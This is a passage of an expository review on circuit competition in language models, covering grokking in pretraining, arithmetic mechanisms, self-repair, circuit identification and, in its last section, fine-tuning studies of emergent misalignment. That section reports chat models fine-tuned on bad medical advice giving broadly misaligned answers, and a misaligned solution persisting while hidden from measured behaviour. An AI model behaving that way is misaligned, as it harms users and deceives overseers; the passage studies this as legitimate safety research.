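In small networks, the shift from a memorising circuit to a generalising one is the best-studied case of circuit competition. One research group reported a similar shift in a 7-billion-parameter language model in 2025. Their measurements show that some abilities appear long after the loss on related text has levelled off, but not that one circuit replaced another. Part of the delay is due to how the researchers grouped their data.

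### Why the small-network definition doesn't fit

In the grokking experiments, researchers trained a network on the same examples many times and tested it on held-out examples of the same task. In pretraining, a language model is trained on most text about once. It learns to predict tokens, but researchers then test it on different tasks, such as maths problems or code.

A third difference is that the loss on a passage can reach its final level before the model has trained on it, because the model has already learned from similar text. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), the study of the 7-billion-parameter model, calls such passages "memorised" but acknowledges that earlier work might have counted this as generalisation.

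A large training set removed the delay before generalisation in modular addition, and model size also affects this delay. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers on modular division. They propose that the delay, known as grokking, occurs when a network can memorise the answers faster than it can learn the rule. As models grew, memorising sped up more than generalising, so larger models were more likely to grok. But with about 19,000 training examples, no model size showed a delay in all ten runs. Language models train on far more data, so they may learn many common rules without a separate memorising stage.

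### Ten checkpoints of OLMoE

Li and colleagues studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The researchers compared ten checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1.1 million, on maths, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry.

For each domain, they measured the loss on 10,000 samples of pretraining text. A sample counted as memorised from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value. They set each domain's threshold so that 20% to 25% of its samples qualified before the end of training.

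They also tested each checkpoint on benchmark questions, after removing the 10% that the model was most likely to have seen in training. The raw checkpoints were bad at following instructions, so the researchers first fine-tuned each one briefly on example instructions and answers.

The model memorised different samples at different times, and benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after it had memorised many of them. In maths and code, it had to memorise more samples before scores rose than in the other two domains. Li and colleagues call this local grokking because the timing differs between groups of data.

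To link particular texts to particular questions, they grouped the text samples by the step at which the model memorised them. They grouped the questions by the step from which the model's answers were stably correct, which allowed at most one later error. They then paired each text group with a different question group, choosing the pairs that made the overall similarity in meaning as high as possible. The conference version of the study, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026), shows four pairs from maths:

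| Model memorised the text at step | Model answered the paired questions from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

In every pair, the loss on the text is flat by the time accuracy on the questions jumps.

### How much of this comes from the grouping

The jump in accuracy follows from how the researchers defined the groups. The model must have got every question that it answered correctly and stably from step 490,000 wrong at the previous checkpoint, since a correct answer there would have put the question in an earlier group. Accuracy on this group must therefore rise from zero to nearly 100% at step 490,000. Random guessing would produce the same jump if enough questions happened to meet the group's definition.

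The way samples are selected also guarantees the flat loss, because a text sample enters a group only if its loss barely differs from its final value at every later checkpoint. We can't tell from either curve whether the model learned gradually or abruptly.

The choice of pairs makes long delays between paired groups likely, although the grouping doesn't fix the delay. Li and colleagues chose the four earliest text groups because these leave the most checkpoints to study afterwards. If there were one question group at each of the nine checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 980,000, pairing the four text groups with these at random would give an average delay of about 305,000 steps. If the question groups ran from step 125,000 to step 1.1 million instead, the average would be about 427,000. The four reported delays average 335,000 steps, so their length is no evidence of a link between the text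 and the questions.

The order of the four pairs is slightly better evidence. The later the model learned the text in a pair, the later it solved the matching questions, and random pairing would produce that order only one time in 24. The pairing may therefore reflect something real, such as a shared level of difficulty.

The delay also depends on what counts as memorised. In their sensitivity check, Li and colleagues tried loss thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 22% and 14% for the correct token. A model that had stored a passage word for word would give the correct tokens much higher probabilities. Solving a maths problem is a harder test than reaching one of these thresholds on a web page about maths, so we would expect a delay even if the model used a single mechanism that improved steadily.

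The rise in benchmark scores for a whole domain doesn't depend on these groups. It supports the more modest claim that a model can keep improving at related tasks while its loss on some training text stays flat.

### What the expert pathways show

Li and colleagues also looked for a change inside the model, using the experts that each text activates. For each layer, they ranked the experts by their average routing weight across the text and kept the top ones until their weights totalled more than 0.7. They then joined the lists from all layers into one sequence, the text's pathway. The distance between two pathways is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

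Pathways were similar early in training, then grew apart, and became more similar again after the model had memorised the texts. Early layers changed most, while pathways in the last layer grew further apart. The overall change was small, with the average distance across all domains staying between roughly 525 and 555 edits. By a second measure, each text's choice of experts also changed more smoothly from one layer to the next.

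Across the four domains, the correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 for pathway distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for smoothness, compared with between −0.07 and 0.79 for training loss. But Li and colleagues used only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, and the rank correlations they report are consistent with only about five checkpoints per domain. Over so few points, any two quantities that change steadily will be strongly correlated, so the number of training steps would probably predict accuracy about as well.

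Li and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Mixture-of-experts training usually pushes the router to spread its choices evenly, which could have changed all the pathways together. But distances between maths and code texts did not steadily decline, and how evenly a text used the experts explained only about 6% of the variance in distance. The pathway results also held in a 55-million-parameter model that the researchers trained themselves and tested without fine-tuning.

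An increase in pathway similarity doesn't show that a generalising circuit replaced a memorising one. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) argues that similar internal representations are enough to explain similar use of experts, and confirms the relation in five pretrained models. The OLMoE result may therefore mean only that the model came to represent related texts more alike. An expert can also hold many circuits, including memorised facts, so two texts that activate the same experts may rely on different computations.

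Unlike Nanda and colleagues, who studied modular addition, Li and colleagues did not identify a memorising or generalising circuit in OLMoE, or use ablation to look for one. Their result is compatible with a shift from one circuit to the other, but it doesn't establish that the two circuits exist, which the claim of a shift assumes.

### Phrases the model has seen before

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, avoids the built-in jump by grouping test questions according to the training text. The paper criticises the OLMoE work for fine-tuning before each test, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the gains, and for lacking a held-out set like the one in a grokking experiment.

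The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps. They tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, where the model had to give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each pair, they picked out the short phrase that contained the difference, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches". If either version appeared word for word in the training text, they counted the pair as exposed.

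In the main experiments, with the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy on five kinds of grammar reached 80% on exposed pairs between 100 and 900 steps before it did on unexposed pairs. Random splits of the same size seldom produced lags as long, and the preference for the grammatical sentence usually also grew when measured on a continuous scale. A sixth kind of grammar showed no lag. The researchers had already excluded most of the benchmark's 67 sets of pairs, including 19 that the models learned too early and 27 on which accuracy never reached 80%.

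This is better evidence of delayed generalisation than the OLMoE pairs, but the two groups differ in more than exposure. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner. The random splits don't control for this. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have got some pairs right before it was trained on their phrases.

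The lag is also compatible with a single circuit that works first for familiar words and later for rare ones. Muckatira and colleagues found that attention to the grammatically relevant word increased most in a few heads, but the model's internal differences between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences spread over more independent directions after it generalised. In Merrill and colleagues' sparse-parity network, by contrast, a few neurons took over from the rest, although that experiment used a different measure.

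### A model that kept memorising

Training a network for longer doesn't always make it switch from memorising to generalising. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained small transformers to add and subtract single digits on 196 of the 200 possible problems, holding out the four that combine 5 and 7. A model with about 1,460 parameters solved all four. The three larger models, with about 5,000, 20,000 and 10.6 million parameters, learned the training problems perfectly but failed on every held-out one. The largest still failed after 1.5 million training iterations.

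Barron and White conclude that memorising can be a stable endpoint, particularly in larger models. In a separate experiment, the larger models memorised 50 capital cities, while the smallest recalled only about 8%. When Barron and White trained models on capitals and arithmetic together, none solved the held-out arithmetic. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added random answers to modular addition, although their largest models overcame it.

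A test of four problems is very small, and the models differed in more than size. In the main runs, the three smaller models had a learning rate 1,000 times that of the largest. A control experiment gave all the models the same weight decay and dropout, but that doesn't rule out an effect of learning rate. Barron and White also report one result for each size, and *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) shows that claims about grokking based on a single set of random starting values can mislead.

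The result doesn't contradict the efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues, since in a large model, storing 196 answers may need smaller parameters than implementing a rule. The successful model also hadn't learned arithmetic in general. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single digits, it got none of the additions and about 5% of the subtractions right.

Barron and White cite a 2022 study by Tirumala and colleagues in which large language models memorised substantial parts of their training data without the usual signs of overfitting. This suggests that memorising and generalising can coexist across a model's range of tasks, though it doesn't show how circuits for a single task compete.

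### Late generalisation without a new reasoning path

A jump in accuracy on new questions may also come from an old circuit starting to work on more inputs. The best evidence comes from questions that combine two facts. To work out when Barack's wife was born, for example, a model needs to recall that his wife is Michelle and then recall her birth year. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, a 2024 paper by Boshi Wang and colleagues, reported that small transformers could learn to combine facts, but only after training long past fitting the training examples. It linked the delayed success to the formation of a generalising circuit.

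He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested whether the long delay produces a new way of reasoning. They trained transformers on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combined two facts. They kept a set of 2,000 facts out of these questions, so those facts appeared in training only on their own. To follow the models' reasoning, they translated the intermediate layers into words and checked whether the linking entity (Michelle, in the example) appeared before the answer.

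The model fitted its training questions by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to produce the correct linking entity for questions about the reserved facts. It did not reliably use that entity to get the answer until about step 1 million. On questions that combined ordinary facts, however, models followed the same path whether or not they had grokked. He and colleagues conclude that the path forms early and that grokking gradually connects the remaining facts to it.

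They supported this by adding training questions that combined each reserved fact with ordinary ones. The model then needed only about 300,000 steps, and every correct answer to the test questions went through the linking entity. This kind of delay came from a lack of examples that combined the reserved facts with others. Circuit competition could still have affected how the path first formed, but the late rise in accuracy didn't require a new path to replace the old one.

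A late rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has formed the expected circuit either. When the added questions used the reserved facts only as the second step, accuracy still rose late in training, but the models did not reach the correct answers through the linking entity. These models also failed to combine new facts with old ones after fine-tuning. Models with the expected circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first step, but not as the second.

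If OLMoE's benchmark gains have a similar cause, they may come from applying existing circuits to more questions. But He and colleagues studied only transformers that reuse the same parameters in successive layers, and they caution that their results may not extend to standard ones. In a standard transformer, an early layer may identify Michelle, but the later layers haven't learned to look up her birth year from that layer's output.

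## Do trained language models use one mechanism per task or several?

Researchers can examine a trained language model to see how many circuits remain, but not how they formed. Addition is a good task to start with because researchers already know which circuit a small network learns for modular (clock-face) addition and can look for it in larger models.

### Addition on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this circuit in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on general text. The models added two numbers from 0 to 99 correctly 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time, respectively.

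The models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, a shape Kantamneni and Tegmark call a helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle of period 10. To add two numbers, the models produce the helix for the sum, and later layers extract the answer from it. This resembles the trigonometric circuit in small networks, but the frequencies in those networks differed from run to run, while the periods here suit numbers written in base ten.

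To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on one sum and then on another with a different first number. During the second run, they replaced the model's representation of that number with the one from the first run and measured how much the logit of the first sum's answer rose. At the most effective layer, the original representation raised it by 8.34. A representation rebuilt from only the helix's line and circles raised it by 7.21, 86% as much, while one rebuilt from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09.

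The evidence for the later steps is less complete. In GPT-J, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. With only 1% of its MLP neurons working normally, the model still solved 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from the helix, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs.

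However, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers' angles. Small networks can do this step in more than one way, and some use the Pizza algorithm. Finding a helix for the sum therefore doesn't show how the model produced it. They also acknowledge that the trigonometric method may be one of several in the same model. The helix for the sum had less effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

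### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion after studying two of the same models. They examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In their account, the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to problems whose first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but many of them slightly raise the correct number's logit, which ends up the highest.

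In Llama3-8B, 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, about 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. They counted a neuron as matching a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule covers, which is a fairly loose standard.

Ablation supports the idea that the rules work together. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. In a second test, they identified the rules that should apply to each problem and removed neurons from several of them at once. This hurt performance far more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. They report that their arithmetic circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance,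 but the circuit includes whole MLP layers, so that figure doesn't measure how much the rules alone explain.

These rules fall between memorising and generalising circuits. A stored answer covers one problem, a rule about even first numbers covers half of them, and a general algorithm covers them all. If language models have many such intermediate circuits, as Varma and colleagues expected, they may learn addition without the sudden switch seen in small networks.

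### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two studies disagree about whether the model follows one algorithm, but their descriptions of individual neurons are compatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically to the first number, the second number and the sum. Nikankin and colleagues would describe a neuron that responds to every second value of the first number as implementing a rule about evenness. They accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

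Some rules require more information than the circles provide. For example, 50 and 150 share a position on the circle of period 100, so a neuron that activates for answers between 150 and 180 must also use the line or some other information about size.

The studies also used different ranges of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition of numbers below 100, and they found signs that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000 with Llama3-8B. A model could use the trigonometric method for small numbers and rely more on separate rules for large ones.

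Researchers still disagree about how the parts connect. In the trigonometric account, late layers depend on a helix for the sum built by earlier layers. In the heuristic account, many neurons detect patterns in the problem and contribute independently. Researchers could test this in GPT-J by removing the helix for the sum after layer 18 while leaving the helices for the two original numbers. If late neurons still responded to particular ranges of the sum, they would have to be computing the sum in some other way.

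In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a third arrangement in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path produces a rough answer of about 92, and another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together, they give 95. A helix could support both paths, with the line and the largest circle giving the rough size and the smaller circles giving the last digit. This connection is only a possibility because the studies examined different models.

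### Partial answers can survive together

The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are both needed, so they don't compete the way a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit do. A simple calculation shows why training would keep both.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely answers. The correct one has a probability of 0.01, so the loss is $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$. A path that narrows the choice to ten neighbouring numbers raises this probability to 0.1 and lowers the loss to 2.3. A path that finds only the last digit does the same. With both paths, only one answer is left and the loss is zero.

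Each path therefore lowers the loss by 2.3, whether or not the other has formed. The size of the gradient on the correct logit also barely changes, falling from 0.99 before any path forms to 0.9 after the first one does. If the first path had supplied the whole answer, the second would have had almost no gradient left.

The same reasoning applies to many of the heuristics, because they give different information about the answer, such as whether it is even or roughly how large it is. But some heuristics do overlap. When the researchers removed one, the model still solved most of the problems that heuristic covers, which suggests that others supply some of the same information. Competition is more likely between overlapping heuristics than between complementary ones.

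GPT-J may also have a weak method that competes with the trigonometric one, in which it adds two numbers by adding their positions on the line. Preliminary results from Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that GPT-J would be much less accurate this way, because those positions are noisy. When they left the line out of the rebuilt record, the effect on the answer fell only from 7.21 to 6.83. A method based on the line alone therefore seems to play a minor part in the finished model, but it could have mattered more earlier in training.

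### Self-repair

Overlap of this kind makes ablation less reliable because of self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the missing one.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model, later layers compensated, though only partially on average. They used prompts that required a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, while most of the others hardly changed. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so it had not been trained to work with parts switched off.

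In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect with smaller ablations and ordinary text. They removed one attention head at a time from several families of models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. Before removing each head, they measured its direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

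Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens there was little or none, and for others the correct logit rose after the head was removed.

### How much repair comes from normalisation?

Part of this repair requires no other circuit. The last normalisation layer divides the final record by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the record makes that number smaller, which increases the contribution of the remaining components.

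Let $S$ be the number that the model divides by in an ordinary run and $S'$ the number after the ablation. If $z$ is the original logit of the correct token and $\Delta$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then for a head with no later components to influence, the logit changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta.$$

For example, suppose that the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the lost contribution.

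Rushing and Nanda checked this with a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The ratio was above 1 for about 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and for all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Elsewhere they say it explains up to around 30% of self-repair, which is a smaller amount. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and total repair of 0.3, the first statement gives about 0.15 and the second gives up to about 0.09. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to limit extreme values before averaging.

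Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no standby circuit has taken over the head's work. In Llama-7B, on more than 40% of the tokens tested, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Different neurons compensated on different prompts.

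### Spare copies and rival algorithms

Some models contain backup heads. In GPT-2, certain heads copy a name from earlier in a sentence. For example, they raise the logit of "Tom" after "Ann and Tom met before Ann gave a book to". When researchers ablate these heads, backup heads in later layers copy the name instead. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. The backup heads begin copying names when they are given the information that the first heads normally receive.

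One explanation is that each layer improves on the answer so far. An early head copies the name and leaves a signal that it has been copied, and later heads that could also copy it stay inactive when that signal is present. Rushing and Nanda consider this speculative and list evidence against it. For instance, induction heads and the heads that supply them with the previous token don't seem to have this kind of backup.

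Backup heads are spare copies of one algorithm. They show that a model has redundant parts, but they provide little evidence about whether a better algorithm eliminates a worse one. The theory of circuit competition allows for such copies, since exact duplicates grow at the same rate and neither removes the remaining error before the other can grow.

Rival algorithms use different methods to reach an answer, so they give different outputs on some inputs. In a document about Alan Baker, for example, an induction head would predict "Baker" after "Alan", while the memorised pair "Alan Turing" would favour "Turing". Two heads that copy the name "Tom" in the same way would give the same output on every input. Finding two rival algorithms that both survive training would therefore be stronger evidence against winner-take-all than finding any number of backup heads.

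Self-repair also happens while the model processes a single prompt, with its parameters fixed. When one head becomes active because another is missing, that doesn't show that one head's growth held back the other's during training.

### The number of circuits depends on how researchers look

Researchers could try to answer this question by finding the circuit for each of many tasks and counting the distinct circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show why this is difficult. They examined six tasks in five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, copying a name, finding an object's colour in a passage, and two sets of science questions.

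They used two automatic methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate how much each component affects the answer. For each example, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and again with individual MLP neurons.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks: EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks: RelP | Neurons: EAP-IG | Neurons: RelP |
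|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Examples of the same task used mostly the same heads and blocks, but this overlap is weak evidence for one circuit per task. With circuits found by EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as ablating the task's own, so the components are important mostly for the model's behavior in general.

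The high figure for reuse is also partly due to the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, counting attention heads and MLP blocks, and only 26 are MLP blocks. An example's circuit contains 24 components, and for addition, nearly all of them are MLP blocks under EAP-IG. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from the same 26 must share at least 22, an overlap of about 92%, whatever the model is doing. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two rival circuits could easily fit inside the same one.

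At the level of neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks but varied widely between examples. This variation is weak evidence for a bag of heuristics. Different problems would call for different rules, but each example's circuit included 10% of all neurons, and only a small number of those may matter much. Removing the few neurons that recurred across examples usually damaged performance.

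When Li and Subramani ablated heads and blocks that belonged to the addition circuit but not to the circuit for another task, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. By contrast, ablating the equivalent components for other tasks harmed the rest about as much as the task itself. Addition may therefore be one of the easier tasks in which to find rival circuits, and a poor guide to how the model performs other tasks.

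The two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, often selected different components for a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task in the same model, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap would share about 37% of their components. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A researcher using two methods could therefore find two circuits for one behaviour even if the model had only one mechanism for it.

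Merullo and colleagues, cited by Li and Subramani, found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. But unrelated tasks can also share many components, so a figure like this should be compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks.

### Circuits at different stages of pretraining

Li and Subramani repeated part of their analysis on ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a smaller model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They used a stricter standard this time, counting a component only if it appeared in at least 95% of a task's examples, so these figures aren't comparable with the median of 88.6%.

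Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, less than 1% of training, when it ranged from 44% to 67% across tasks. Most of the decline came between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage of pretraining, reuse was between 0% and 26%. The examples became less alike in the components they use, whereas we might expect them to become more alike if a single circuit were gradually taking over each task.

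For most tasks, however, the early circuits came from a model that couldn't yet do the task. Accuracy on addition, the science questions and finding colours stayed near chance through most of training and rose sharply only in a short final stage on selected data, when addition went from 2% to 37%. High reuse early on may mean only that the model still processed all inputs in much the same way.

Name copying is more informative because its circuit already mattered early in training. The researchers compared ablating a larger version of this circuit, drawn from the top 30% of components, with ablating a similar set of random components. From 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating the random components did, by 50% to 70% of the model's original accuracy. After the final stage, the difference was only 9% to 13%.

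This might mean that other mechanisms had taken over part of the task. But the difference is harder to interpret because the model has only 272 heads and blocks, and removing random ones can greatly reduce performance. Li and Subramani didn't identify a second name-copying circuit that grew as the first became less important.

Components can also change without the algorithm changing. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that the algorithms they studied in Pythia models stayed the same through training while different attention heads came to carry them out. This result is compatible with reuse in OLMo-2-1B, because it concerns changes over time and reuse concerns differences between examples at one checkpoint. In both cases, a researcher who followed only the heads could wrongly conclude that one algorithm had outcompeted another.

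### Do several surviving mechanisms rule out earlier competition?

A finished model with several mechanisms may still have gone through a period of competition. In the small networks of Ding and colleagues, 29 frequencies were present at the start and only three to five survived. A researcher who saw only the final network would find several circuits working together and might not realize that the others had been eliminated. Language models that add with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 could also have had other periods early in training and lost them by the end.

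Nikankin and colleagues looked for an earlier mechanism in Pythia-6.9B by examining checkpoints about every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. Removing 25 of the relevant neurons from each layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint, so the model depended on heuristics throughout. The researchers conclude that the heuristics didn't replace another mechanism.

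This is the most direct evidence on whether one addition mechanism displaced another during pretraining, but it begins 16% of the way through. Step 23,000 was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so any mechanism that produced the first correct answers could have disappeared before then. Induction heads in Pythia models appear at about step 1,000, so important circuits can form well before the period the researchers examined.

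The ablation also can't rule out a second mechanism that uses the same neurons. If the trigonometric method and the heuristics are two descriptions of those neurons, removing the neurons would disable both. To tell the two methods apart, a researcher would need problems on which they make different mistakes.

Some neurons lost their role in the heuristics during training. Those that kept it until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at the earlier checkpoints. The growing rules may have removed the error that kept the other neurons useful, or those neurons may have taken on a different function. Nikankin and colleagues didn't intervene during training, so we can't tell which from their data.

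Researchers could use Pythia's public checkpoints for a first check that requires no new training. They could measure the strength of every period in the model's number representations from the beginning of training, as Ding and colleagues did in small networks. If many periods grew at first and all but a few then shrank, addition in a language model would have followed at least the first part of the pattern seen in toy models. To show that the remaining periods caused the others to shrink, researchers would still have to retrain the model with one of the remaining periods suppressed.

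## Does one solution win when a pretrained model is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a small set of new examples. It takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can push one large model towards two solutions and see which one lasts. In the experiments so far, one solution has usually won. But these solutions were kinds of behaviour or answer formats, and nobody has traced the circuits behind them part by part.

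### Forcing a narrow solution

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples from one field, such as bad medical advice, often makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model can fit the medical examples with either of two solutions, giving bad advice only about medicine or behaving badly in general.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked why training leads to the general solution. They fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

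Soligo and colleagues used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add the product of two thin matrices to a layer's original weight matrix. Training adjusts only the two thin matrices. The rank limits how many independent directions the adapter can add to the layer's output, so a rank-1 adapter can add only one. They trained adapters of rank 1 and rank 32 in layer 24, and also a steering vector, which is a single vector added to the model's activations at that layer.

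The narrow solution was hard to get. When they mixed in good advice from other fields, the model still became generally misaligned with only a sixth of the examples bad. Diluting the bad advice to 1:12 removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. They finally added a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}.$$

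$D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the fine-tuned model's token probabilities on non-medical examples have moved from the original model's. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. With a large enough $\lambda$, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

With a smaller $\lambda$, some models also seemed perfectly narrow, but they became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the adapter's parameters. They had learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show in their answers. A behaviour can therefore fall to zero while the mechanism behind it remains.

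### Efficiency, stability and reversion

To compare efficiency, Soligo and colleagues rescaled each trained solution to a range of parameter norms and measured its loss on the medical examples at each norm. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

To compare stability, they replaced the trained parameters $x$ with

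$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y,$$

where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, 80% of the original vector remains. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

When they then removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the steering vector and the adapters all reverted to the general one. Training from two different starting points ended in general misalignment, whereas in clock-face addition the outcome depended partly on where the network started.

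This reversion is better evidence than the difference in loss, because the method partly causes that difference. The general solution was trained to minimise only the medical loss, while the narrow one was also trained to minimise the penalty, so we would expect the narrow one to fit the medical examples less well. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that a KL penalty also makes it much harder for models to learn harmless tasks that differ from what they already do.

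In the comments below the post, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow solution's loss may also be higher because it has to detect medical questions, and rare confident failures increase the loss sharply. Suppose the general solution always gives the expected token a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. A narrow solution that gives it 0.95 in nine cases out of ten and 0.01 in the tenth has a higher average probability (0.86) but also a higher average loss (0.51). A commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions. The researchers had not yet tested the explanation.

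This measure of efficiency differs from the one used for small networks in two ways. First, Varma and colleagues compared the norms that two circuits need to produce the same logits. Here the two solutions give different outputs even on the training examples, so the single-winner theorem doesn't apply, and the general solution may win only because it removes more error. Second, the norm here covers only the adapter, whereas in a network trained from scratch each circuit's norm includes everything the circuit needs. The adapter only has to activate whatever pretraining built to represent harmful behaviour, so a low norm means a solution is easy to reach from this particular model.

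One observation does resemble the critical dataset size in modular addition. Soligo and colleagues also got a narrow solution by training repeatedly on very few examples, about four for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for rank 32. With five examples, the rank-1 adapter sometimes became generally misaligned. But the narrow models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

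### An abrupt transition that is hard to reproduce

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Turner and colleagues, reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour during the training of a rank-1 adapter. Soligo and colleagues saw no such transition with the steering vector, and believe that in adapters it is an artefact of learning several components at once. That would make sense, because an adapter's effect is the product of two matrices, so it grows slowly at first and then faster, like the two-parameter circuits that compete to reduce the remaining error. If so, the transition results from the form of the adapter and is little evidence about competition.

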